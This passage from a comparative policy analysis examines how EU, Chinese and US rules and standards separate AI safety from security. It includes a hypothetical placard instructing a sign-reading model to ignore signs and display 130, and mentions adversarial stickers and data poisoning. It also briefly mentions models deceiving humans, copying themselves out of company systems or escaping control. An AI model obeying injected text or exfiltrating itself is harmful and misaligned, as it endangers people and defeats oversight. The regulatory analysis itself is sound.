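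The definition itself helps, because it mentions health alongside *Sicherheit*, *sécurité* or *seguridad*, which suggests accidents. The part about property is less clear. French security guards and police provide *la sécurité des personnes et des biens*, so the French definition sounds as if it could include a burglar alarm, while "safety of property" in English sounds more like protection from fire or flood.

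The German wording on misuse is more precise than the English. Article 9 requires providers to consider the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which in Guide 51 means predictable behaviour such as a child's. The German definition, reproduced by the regional media regulator Medienanstalt RLP (2025), uses the term *Fehlanwendung*, or "misapplication". The Omnibus uses the same English phrase in its new ban on AI systems that make fake nude pictures of real people, where it includes users deliberately getting around a system's safeguards. The German version of the ban uses *missbräuchliche Nutzung*, or "abusive use". French, like English, uses one phrase for both.

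A German company might therefore conclude that Article 9 concerns honest mistakes, while an Irish company might think it has to consider malicious users too. The German text also translates "malfunctioning" as *Störung* in the definition of a safety component but as *Fehlfunktion* in Article 6(1b). *Störung* can mean outside interference, as in *Störsender* (a radio jammer), while *Fehlfunktion* suggests a fault within the system.

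These differences probably won't decide many cases. When the language versions of a law differ, the EU's Court of Justice compares them and looks at the law's purpose, so no company can rely on the German wording alone. The differences matter more before a case gets to court, when an engineer working from one language version decides what to test.

### Article 15, mud and stickers

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it up throughout their life. It treats the three separately:

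- **Accuracy** is how often the system gets the right answer. Providers have to state it in the instructions for use.
- **Robustness** is resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup systems are one way to achieve it.
- **Cybersecurity** is resilience to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the system behaves. The article names attacks peculiar to AI, such as planting false examples in the training data or designing inputs that cause a mistake.

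The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the paragraph that requires this doesn't mention cybersecurity. This fits the pattern in engineering standards, where IEC 61508 sets failure rates and its security counterpart describes attackers.

A misread road sign shows how the division works. The Act applies to cars only indirectly, so this example uses an invented system that it would cover directly. A motorway operator uses AI cameras to read the temporary speed signs at roadworks and repeat the limit on overhead displays. The system is a safety component in road traffic. It reads a 50 as an 80, and lorries approach the workers too fast.

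| | Mud covers part of the sign | Someone designed a sticker to fool the camera |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | Robustness, Article 15(4) | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) |
| **Draft European standard** | prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness | prEN 18282, on cybersecurity |
| **Test** | Photograph many signs in different states of dirt, light and weather, and count the errors | Have skilled people design stickers against the model, and record which ones work |
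| **Possible result** | "It misreads 2 dirty signs in 1,000" | "Testers with a copy of the model fooled it within a week. Testers without one failed" |

Vehicle regulations set a carmaker's obligations. A clause reproduced on ai-act-law.eu requires future EU vehicle rules to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when the AI is a safety component, which leaves the Commission more freedom than if it had to copy them. Carmakers already divide the problem in much the same way, using ISO/PAS 8800 for AI safety problems such as the mud and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity problems such as the sticker.

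Suppose, though, that a teenager who doesn't know about the camera puts a band's sticker on the sign. The act is deliberate, but nobody designed the sticker to cause a mistake or meant to exploit anything. Legally, the sticker counts as an inconsistency in the surroundings, like the mud. But the robustness testers may have photographed only dirt, snow and glare and left stickers to the security team, which may have tested only stickers that an expert designed. Both teams could then miss a risk that Article 15 covers.

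The phrase "unauthorised third parties" raises a different problem. A roadworks supervisor who is allowed to move the signs might deliberately cover one to keep traffic flowing. This isn't an accident, but the supervisor is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. The provider should identify this risk in the Article 9 risk assessment if "misuse" there has its broader English sense.

Article 15 also doesn't rank its three requirements. Training the model on doctored signs can make it harder to fool but slightly worse at reading clean signs, which are far more common. The provider has to find a balance that it can defend as "appropriate".

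### Three draft standards

Most providers will want to follow a harmonised standard instead of working out alone what "appropriate" means. CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, gave the job of writing the standards to a joint committee, which divided the AI Act's requirements among several drafts, three of which are relevant to the sign.

According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the risk management draft requires providers to identify hazards to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate the risks, control them and monitor whether the controls work. Providers must also set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. They have to assess both mud and stickers, since either could lead to a road worker being injured. The robustness draft then covers the mud, and the cybersecurity draft covers the sticker.

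The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers the attacks listed in Article 15 in nearly the same words. According to DIN's project page, the draft addresses cybersecurity specifically for AI systems "and not conventional cybersecurity". But Article 15 also covers an attacker who steals a password and changes the number on the overhead display, because an outsider is trying to alter the system's output, even though the attack uses no AI technique. A provider could therefore do everything in prEN 18282 and still leave the password unprotected.

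The risk management draft also poses a problem, because providers must estimate the sticker risk without any useful data. A provider might enter a very low, nearly meaningless number because such an attack has never happened, and then decide that the risk is acceptable without involving the security team.

The drafts were late. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after it was due, according to the catalogue entry *prEN 18282* (iTeh Standards, 2026). The draft of prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026), went to national members the same month.

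To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had agreed, as an exceptional measure, that if national members approve a draft at this stage, they can skip the formal vote and leave the members' comments for the next version. So even if someone noticed in 2026 that neither draft covered the teenager's sticker, the first edition might still be published with that gap. The cause would be the deadline, since the people drafting these standards clearly know the difference between robustness and cybersecurity.

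### The Cyber Resilience Act

Conventional cybersecurity has its own EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024). It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network, although cars and medical devices have separate rules. For example, manufacturers must protect their products from unauthorised access and fix vulnerabilities after the sale.

A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act as well. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act already set this rule, and the Omnibus repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule applies if the product and the manufacturer's process for handling vulnerabilities both meet the essential cybersecurity requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows that the product reaches the level of protection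 required by Article 15.

Under the last condition, a manufacturer that encrypts every connection still can't use the shortcut if a sticker can fool its camera. The new paragraph in the AI Act refers to these conditions without spelling them out, so a hurried reader could think that ordinary cybersecurity is enough.

The shortcut doesn't extend to accuracy or robustness, so the motorway system's maker still has to test how it copes with mud. Meeting a single requirement can satisfy both laws here only because both address attackers. The timing is slightly awkward because, according to Hannes Snellman, the relevant part of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for critical infrastructure.

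### "Safety and Security" for general-purpose models

Models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots, come under another part of the AI Act. Providers of the most capable ones can follow a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign up to its "Safety and Security" chapter cover both subjects in a single framework and in a single report for each model.

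When the code turns to what companies should do about the risks, it separates the two:

- **Safety mitigations** change what the model does or who can use it. Companies can filter the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, or release it in stages.
- **Security mitigations** stop people from stealing the model or getting into it without permission. Companies first have to say which attackers they intend to stop, including outsiders and their own staff.

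The code exempts a model from the security commitment, but not the safety commitment, if a more capable model is already free to download, since guarding it would achieve little. The code also treats a model that copies itself out of the company's computers as a kind of insider threat, so security can include failures with no human attacker.

The code treats jailbreaks as a safety matter and calls for safety mitigations that hold up against people trying to defeat them. But Article 15 treats an input designed to make a high-risk system go wrong as a cybersecurity matter. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, because the code was written with a chatbot that helps someone build a weapon in mind, and Article 15 was written for systems that an outsider might sabotage. As a result, the same jailbreak can count as a safety problem for the company that makes the model and a security problem for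 the company that builds a product on it.

The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The Omnibus states that such codes give no presumption of conformity, although a provider can rely on one that the Commission has judged adequate.

Suppose the motorway operator's cameras use a general-purpose model, and someone puts a placard beside the roadworks telling the AI to ignore the signs and display 130. The model's maker may never have tested for this, because the code concentrates on very large-scale risks, which don't include a wrong speed limit. The company that built the motorway system, its provider, has a duty under Article 15 but can't retrain another company's model. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. If that agreement covers only the model's "safety", the provider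 may have no right to the results of tests against attackers.

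## What does China's single word cover, and what must developers test?

China's AI rules use the word *ānquán*, which means both safety and security. In Chinese policy, the word also covers the stability of the political system and the protection of official culture. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must complete a single assessment of whether the chatbot invades privacy, discriminates against women or encourages anyone to overthrow the state.

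### Political and cultural *ānquán*

In April 2014, Xi Jinping set out a "holistic" concept of national security, *zǒngtǐ guójiā ānquán guān*, and listed eleven kinds of *ānquán*. The list included military and territorial *ānquán*, as it would in most countries, but also politics, culture, society, ecology and information. The National Security Law of 2015 adopted the concept, and later official lists have about twenty kinds, including AI.

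Political *ānquán*, the root of the other kinds under the concept, mainly means that the Communist Party stays in power and the socialist system survives. Cultural *ānquán* includes protecting official values from rival ideas. A chatbot that argues for Tibetan independence is therefore an *ānquán* problem, even if nobody has hacked it and nobody gets hurt. Guide 51 doesn't cover this case, because it defines harm only as damage to people's health, property or the environment. The direction test might cover it, but only if the state counts as part of the chatbot's surroundings.

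The same regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), oversees online content, cybersecurity, data and AI. A standards committee under it, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), writes many of the technical rules for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has not rushed to issue more binding law since its rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through TC260's documents.

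China now also makes AI policy through cybersecurity law. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes amendments, in force since 1 January 2026, that give the 2017 Cybersecurity Law a new focus on AI. In September 2026, David Cowhig published an English translation of an article by Professor Zou Zugeng from a Party newspaper for intellectuals. The translation's title, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law in Cybersecurity*, presents cybersecurity law as a means of guiding AI as a whole.

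### How the Governance Framework sorts risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) gives the fullest official account of what *ānquán* means for AI. It is guidance, with no legal force. The framework attributes risks to technical flaws and to "misuse, abuse, and malicious use of AI". It divides them into "inherent" risks, which come from the models, data and computer systems, and "application" risks, which come from how people use AI and may affect cyberspace, the physical world, people's thinking or ethics.

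This looks like a division between accidents and attacks, but attackers appear in both groups:

| Example | Group in the framework | By the intent test |
|---|---|---|
| A model invents a fact | Inherent | Safety |
| A thief copies a model | Inherent | Security |
| A self-driving car makes a wrong decision and crashes | Application | Safety |
| A terrorist uses a model to design a weapon | Application | Security |
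| An AI system tries to seize control from humans | Application | Safety |

An attack on a model is an inherent risk, while an attack using a model is an application risk. That distinction would have been useful in Britain's debate over the term "AI security".

Some of the framework's other classifications are odder. The framework lists the risk of an AI system becoming uncontrollable last among the "ethical" risks of application, although a model might copy itself and gather resources because of how its developers trained it. It also classes foreign export restrictions on chips as an inherent risk, under supply chains, although they have nothing to do with how a model works.

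The entry on robustness covers both "complex and changing operational environments" and malicious interference. It therefore includes both mud on a road sign and a sticker designed to fool a camera, which the EU's AI Act covers in separate paragraphs. The sticker also falls under a separate entry on adversarial attacks. A developer who works through the whole list will consider both mud and stickers, but one who stops at robustness could test only for mud and believe they had covered the entry.

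TC260 has revised the framework every September. The 2025 version added a third group, "derivative" risks, for the wider effects of AI on jobs, energy and education, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. It also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. An attack and an accident can both reach the top grade, so the grades don't separate safety from security either.

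The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), keeps the three groups and has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. The committee released it on 14 September at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

### "Safety" or "security" in English?

TC260 publishes an official English text of the framework, so its translators have to choose an English word each time *ānquán* appears. They called the document a "Safety" framework and mostly wrote "safety risks". One heading in version 1.0 reads "Safety and security risks", but the text below it introduces the same risks that the rest of the document calls "safety risks".

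Elsewhere, the choice between "safety" and "security" seems to depend on the neighbouring word. One example is a warning that generated content can threaten "the safety of citizens' lives and property, national security, ideological security". The switch to "security" follows ordinary English, which uses "safety" for people and "security" for nations. "Ideological security" is not an everyday English phrase, and an English reader may not realise that it is a type of *ānquán*, like data security.

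*China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), a law firm's briefing, translated the framework's title with "security" instead of "safety". TC260 itself used "security" in the English title of an earlier document, "Basic security requirements", which translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 therefore had "security" requirements for chatbots in February 2024 and a "safety" framework for AI in general that September, though both Chinese titles use *ānquán*.

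CSET's translators explained that the requirements mainly concern accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. This is only partly right, because many of the tests check whether a chatbot will produce forbidden text when a user asks for it, which the user may do deliberately. "Safety" fits better by the direction test, since the text goes from the chatbot to the public.

The framework's translators may have chosen "safety" because Britain's AI Safety Summit, which China attended, had recently made "AI safety" the usual term in diplomacy. They kept it in 2026, after Britain and the United States had dropped the word from their institutes' names. Single words in the translation are weak evidence of policy, however, because the same Chinese word for the third group of risks appears as "secondary" in one heading of version 3.0's English table of contents and "derivative"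 in another.

### What a chatbot has to pass

The 2024 requirements, TC260-003, became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the filing process that the CAC requires for many public services, mainly those with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". In practice, these include most chatbots open to the public.

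Both documents list the same 31 *ānquán* risks in five groups. The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, and update the collection at least once a month:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age, health | 50 |
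| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, privacy, personal information | 20 |
| Failure in specialised services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

CSET's translators note that many of these risks, such as biased algorithms and copyright infringement, are familiar abroad, while others are specific to China's tightly censored internet.

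The company also needs two smaller collections of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the chatbot should refuse to answer, and must cover all the "core values" and discrimination risks. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, occupation and health. A chatbot that refused every question about China would therefore do well on the first collection but fail the second.

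Testers then take samples:

| What they check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of listed risks |
| Answers to the main questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| Answers to the main questions, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks |
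| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Before any of this, the company must check each source of training data, such as a website, and reject it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy".

The 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks together, so a chatbot can pass while failing every question on some of them. Two of the risks concern privacy and personal information, and a collection of 2,000 questions needs only 40 on them. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 20, and a chatbot that got all 20 wrong could still score 98% by answering everything else correctly. A medical chatbot could likewise fail all 40 of its questions on wrong or useless answers and still pass, although the standard separately requires protective measures suited to such uses.

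Political content is harder for developers to neglect. At least 400 of the 2,000 questions must concern the "core values" risks. The refusal test also covers these risks, and the chatbot may answer no more than 15 of its 300 questions. A keyword list of at least 10,000 terms must include 200 for each "core values" risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but it need not include any for privacy.

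Privacy gets more attention in the rules on how companies collect data. Companies need consent before training on people's personal information, and separate consent if it is sensitive. Users must be able to stop a company from training on their conversations, and if this is a menu option, it must take no more than four clicks to reach.

The standard assesses protection against attacks differently from content. Companies must look for hidden backdoors in the model, audit the software they build on, monitor inputs for attacks, and keep the computers that train the model separate from those that serve users. But the assessor mostly checks that plans, logs and records of this work exist. The standard sets no pass mark for how often the model must resist an attack, and its assessment method doesn't include an attempted break-in. A company can therefore receive a precise score for its chatbot's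 political answers, but for its attack monitoring only a finding that the records exist.

Under TC260-003, all these results go into one report. A company that assesses itself needs the signatures of its legal representative, someone responsible for the legal review, and someone responsible for the whole assessment, who may be its head of cybersecurity. That last person could be vouching for both how the chatbot talks about gender and how well its servers resist intruders. A company that misses a requirement doesn't automatically fail the whole assessment, but it has to explain how it plans to fix the problem.

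### How Chinese writers make the distinction

Chinese specialists also use compounds of *ānquán* when they write about AI. In a January 2026 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, contrasts AI *ānquán* with traditional network *ānquán* and data *ānquán*. It considers AI harder to test and its defences less mature. These compounds divide the field by what needs protection, but AI *ānquán* still covers both accidents and attacks.

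Gui Changni (2024), of China's state centre for evaluating information security, writes about "endogenous" *ānquán*, which depends on properties of the AI itself. The article's English abstract uses both "safety" and "security" in one sentence, the first for the field and the second for its characteristics. It then lists *ānquán* again as one of several qualities that AI needs, alongside stability and transparency, so the word names both the whole subject and one part of it. Gui lists the clarifying of key concepts among the field's trends, so people who work in it know of the difficulty.

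Other writers use *ānquán* unmodified and make the cause clear with another noun. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, warns of an AI "Chernobyl accident", using *shìgù*, the ordinary word for an accident. Weng proposes thresholds, worst-case planning, and fault-tolerant backup systems, all familiar to safety engineers. Weng's field is national security policy, so writers can address accidents within the holistic concept as well as outside it.

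### Loss of control

Chinese documents on *ānquán* also cover the dangers of very capable AI. TC260-003 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons, but it included no test for these risks. The 2025 standard drops the passage without replacing it.

The framework has moved in the opposite direction. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that version 2.0 discusses catastrophic risks much more fully. That version warned that terrorists might learn about weapons from AI, and that open models, which anyone can download, could help criminals train malicious ones. It also called for human control at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. The English text uses "loss of control" both for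 misuse, when weapons knowledge reaches the wrong people, and for AI escaping human authority, which can happen without anyone acting maliciously.

Unlike version 1.0, version 3.0 includes "preventing loss of control" among its main principles. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and asks whether the speed and direction of that improvement could exceed what humans can foresee and control.

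This could lead to tests. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into technical standards faster than the United States would, and TC260 had drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0. So far, the tests have concentrated on more ordinary faults. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reports that the authorities have begun building a benchmark for AI models to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

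### Why is the test list so broad?

One explanation for the 31 risks is the breadth of the word *ānquán*. If it covers hackers, accidents, ideology and social order, officials asked to write *ānquán* requirements might put all four subjects in one list.

The omissions are evidence against this. As the framework shows, *ānquán* also covers an AI system that copies itself or helps someone make nerve gas, yet neither danger has its own entry among the 31 risks. A list of questions could easily test whether a system helps with nerve gas, though self-copying would be hard to test that way. Questions about nerve gas might come under the general entry for illegal content. Since the word covers all these dangers, something else must have determined which ones officials chose.

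The state's aims in controlling content explain the choice better. Sheehan and Singer call control of politically sensitive content the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules to date, with privacy and discrimination as secondary concerns. The standard's scope supports their view, because it is aimed at services that can influence public opinion. A concern with *ānquán* in general would apply at least as much to AI in a chemical plant.

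TC260-003 takes its definition of "illegal and unhealthy information" from online content rules that took effect in 2020, before companies offered chatbots of this kind to the public. Those rules list eleven types of illegal information and nine types of unhealthy information. The drafters extended existing censorship rules to a new product, and would probably have done so even if Chinese had separate words for safety and security.

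A broad list of risks also doesn't require a single word for safety and security. English has separate words, yet the original remit of Britain's AI Safety Institute included bias and misinformation. German and Spanish each use one word for both concepts, but the EU's rules on safety components contain no test of political loyalty.

The word may still affect which requirements are grouped together. *Ānquán* makes it seem natural for a cybersecurity committee to set rules on separatism, gender discrimination and software backdoors in one document. The CAC's responsibilities could also explain the grouping, since it already regulated both online content and cybersecurity. Taiwan would be a useful comparison because its officials also write *ānquán* but don't answer to the Communist Party. If Taiwanese requirements for chatbots also combined privacy, discrimination and hacking in one assessment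 but left out loyalty to the political system, it would be plausible that the word led to the grouping and that China's loyalty requirement came from its politics.

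## What do public buyers of AI require, safety or security?

Governments also set requirements for AI as customers. A ministry that buys a chatbot can write into the contract what the supplier must test, disclose and fix, without waiting for a new law. In the United States, most of the general rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, describes OMB's memoranda as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into procedures.

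Three of these memoranda, all from OMB, apply in December 2026. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), issued in April 2025, governs how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), issued the same month, governs how they buy it. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), issued in December 2025, deals with truthfulness and political neutrality.

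### Two signatures for one system

Suppose a federal hospital for veterans wants to buy an AI system that decides which X-rays a doctor looks at first. M-25-21 presumes that AI used for diagnosis or for assessing patients' risk is "high-impact". OMB therefore requires the hospital to:

- test the system before using it
- write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects
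- have a colleague who did not help develop the system review the assessment
- get an official to accept the remaining risk in writing
- monitor the system, train its operators and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe

These are mainly safety requirements, since a missed fracture harms the patient whether or not anyone intended it. But M-25-21 also includes "purposefully inducing AI to misclassify an input" among the risks of using AI. The hospital should therefore consider deliberately altered X-rays as well as blurred ones.

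M-25-22 adds a security requirement. Before the system goes into use, an official must grant an "authorization to operate", the government's usual sign-off on a computer system's information security. A footnote in M-25-21 says that accepting the risk of an AI use is "separate from" this authorization and does not replace it, so the hospital needs both signatures. The opening of M-25-21 groups safety and security together by asking for AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", but the procedure requires a separate decision on each.

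JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that M-25-21 combined AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety into a single "high-impact" category. Its 2024 predecessor, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had kept the two separate. The impact assessment must now document effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The requirement doesn't name injury, although its general wording on the effects of using AI covers it. A hospital that followed the headings literally could therefore discuss discrimination at length and barely mention missed tumours.

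Agencies also have ways around the requirements. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously obstruct critical work, although the agency must normally publish a summary of the reason. AI is high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August the government's personnel office told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside this definition, even though pre-employment screening is presumed high-impact under M-25-21. The Federation of American Scientists observes that this much discretion makes the rules harder to apply consistently.

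### Truth, neutrality and data

M-26-04 covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Suppliers must show that a model answers factual questions truthfully and doesn't favour "ideological dogmas". At a minimum, they must provide an acceptable use policy, user guidance, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary of the model, its data or the whole system. Developers usually include known risks and test scores in such summaries, so agencies receive some safety evidence along with the evidence of neutrality. An agency can ask for more, including details of any red teaming, but M-26-04 mentions red teaming only as a way to find bias.

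The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Agencies are putting it into practice. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff instructions in May. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued contract templates on 20 October and told its buyers that compliance is mandatory.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has its own contract clause for language models. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause is meant mainly to protect government data.

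According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the policy lets the government run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety", unsolicited ideological content and anything else it chooses. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, and within 72 hours any material violation of the policy's contract clause, such as a serious mishandling of government data.

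| Demand | Where | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use, assess impact, provide human oversight | M-25-21 | Safety, and people's rights |
| Monitor for harm to "performance and security" | M-25-21 | Both |
| Give people a human review and a chance to appeal | M-25-21 | Neither |
| Get an authorization to operate | M-25-22 | Security |
| Let the agency test with data the supplier can't see | M-25-22 | Safety, if the tests look for harmful errors |
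| Avoid dependence on one supplier; buy American | M-25-22 | Neither |
| Answer truthfully | M-26-04, GSA clause | Safety where a false answer could hurt someone; otherwise neither |
| Be politically neutral | M-26-04 | Neither |
| Report weaker guardrails | GSA clause | Both |
| Limit foreign control of the model | GSA clause | Security |

The row on testing with hidden data may be the most useful one for safety. If a supplier of an X-ray model has seen the test images, for example, it can train the model on them and get a high score that is a poor guide to how the model will perform on new patients. OMB also wants the test data to resemble the data the system will handle in use.

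### FedRAMP

If the X-ray system runs in the cloud, its supplier will probably go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses cloud services against security controls from a NIST catalogue. Each agency signs its own authorization but can reuse the results of an earlier assessment.

Some failures specific to AI fit this scheme. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. If the instructions make the model reveal restricted information, Precision Federal, a contractor that blogs about FedRAMP, classes this as a failure of access control, which has an entry in the catalogue. But the catalogue sets no limit on how many fractures an X-ray system may miss, and a cloud service could pass every FedRAMP check while its model sent healthy patients to the front of the queue.

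### Britain and Europe

In January 2025, the British government published a *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, with 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. They include assessing threats, securing the supply chain, testing, monitoring the system's behaviour, and properly deleting data and models. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, turned the code into a technical specification that year and then into a European standard, EN 304 223.

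Nearly all of these provisions concern security, but a few also serve safety. One is that developers should design for human oversight, and another is that suppliers should tell users about a system's limitations and the ways it may fail. The code is voluntary, and so is the standard unless a buyer writes it into a contract. Following the standard also gives no presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the standards for that.

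The EU's model contract clauses for buying AI are much broader. A network of public buyers supported by the Commission published the current set in March 2025. It has a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. A city that buys software to help decide who gets housing benefit can attach the full version to its contract. The supplier then has to manage risks, check its data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and reach agreed levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

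The clauses closely follow the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so they require both safety and security and, like Article 15, treat accidental faults separately from deliberate attacks. Cities don't have to use them. But the Act's high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a city that uses the clauses now can hold its supplier to these requirements by contract before the Act does.

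### Do buyers ask for what they can get a certificate for?

One explanation for the emphasis on security in these texts is that proof of security is easier to request. A purchasing officer who knows little about AI can ask for a FedRAMP authorization or a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. Comparable proof that a model behaves safely in use is scarce. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, not how often a particular model makes errors. Medical devices are a partial exception, because the maker of the X-ray system may need clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

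Buyers ask for safety evidence even when no certificate exists for it, so the lack of certificates doesn't decide what they require. M-25-21 requires an impact assessment that no outside body certifies. The EU clauses have required robustness since March 2025, although the harmonised standard that would define it is still a draft. Neutrality is the clearest example. The president had ordered agencies to buy neutral models, but no established certificate for neutrality existed when OMB wrote M-26-04. OMB told agencies to accept suppliers' documents and, if they wanted more, the suppliers' own tests for bias.

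Buyers therefore ask for what their governments care about, whether or not a certificate exists for it. Certificates seem to change who does the work. For security, the supplier pays for one assessment and shows it to every customer. For safety, each hospital has to design its own tests and find a colleague able to criticise the results, which gives it a reason to look for a waiver or decide that its system isn't high-impact. A shared safety assessment might weaken that incentive, but only for buyers who use the system in similar ways, because a model that ranks X-rays well in a large city hospital may do worse in a rural clinic with older machines.

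### Buying for defence

M-25-22 doesn't apply to AI inside national security systems, and M-25-21 exempts the intelligence agencies from its risk management practices. These buyers get their rules from elsewhere. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, describes a presidential directive from June that tells them to adopt AI faster and to protect the most capable models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. The annual defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, is more specific:

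| Provision | What it requires | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | A cybersecurity policy for AI across the whole department | Security |
| Section 1513 | A framework for the cyber and physical security of AI that the department buys | Security |
| Section 1532 | A ban on DeepSeek and other AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers | Security |
| Section 1533 | A common way to assess AI models, and assessments of major systems by 2028 | Both |
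| Intelligence provisions | Policies on how intelligence agencies test AI | Mostly safety and rights |

Section 1513 supports the certificate explanation better than anything in the civilian texts, because Congress attached the new requirement to a certificate that already existed. Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, says Congress wants the framework built into defence contract rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well defence contractors protect information. ARI, an advocacy group that backed the section, lists supply chains, tampering, theft and the reporting of security incidents among the subjects it covers. A lawyer at Freshfields compares the likely result to earlier cybersecurity rules for defence suppliers, which some companies accepted without understanding, while others prepared early and gained an advantage.

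The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of the certification programme, which it had planned to start in November. Section 1513 is still law, so the demand for security remains even though part of the scheme meant to prove it is suspended.

Section 1533 is the main military counterexample. It sets up a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The team will close by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says assessments under the section cover performance, testing, security and ethical principles.

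The intelligence provisions move further from security. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) quotes the qualities that the agencies' tests must evaluate, which include safety but not security: "performance, efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness, and trustworthiness".

Lawfare warns that the Pentagon's assessments under section 1533 may focus less on safety than the law's wording suggests. It reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely" as a core part of what the department means by responsible AI.

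### MIL-STD-882E

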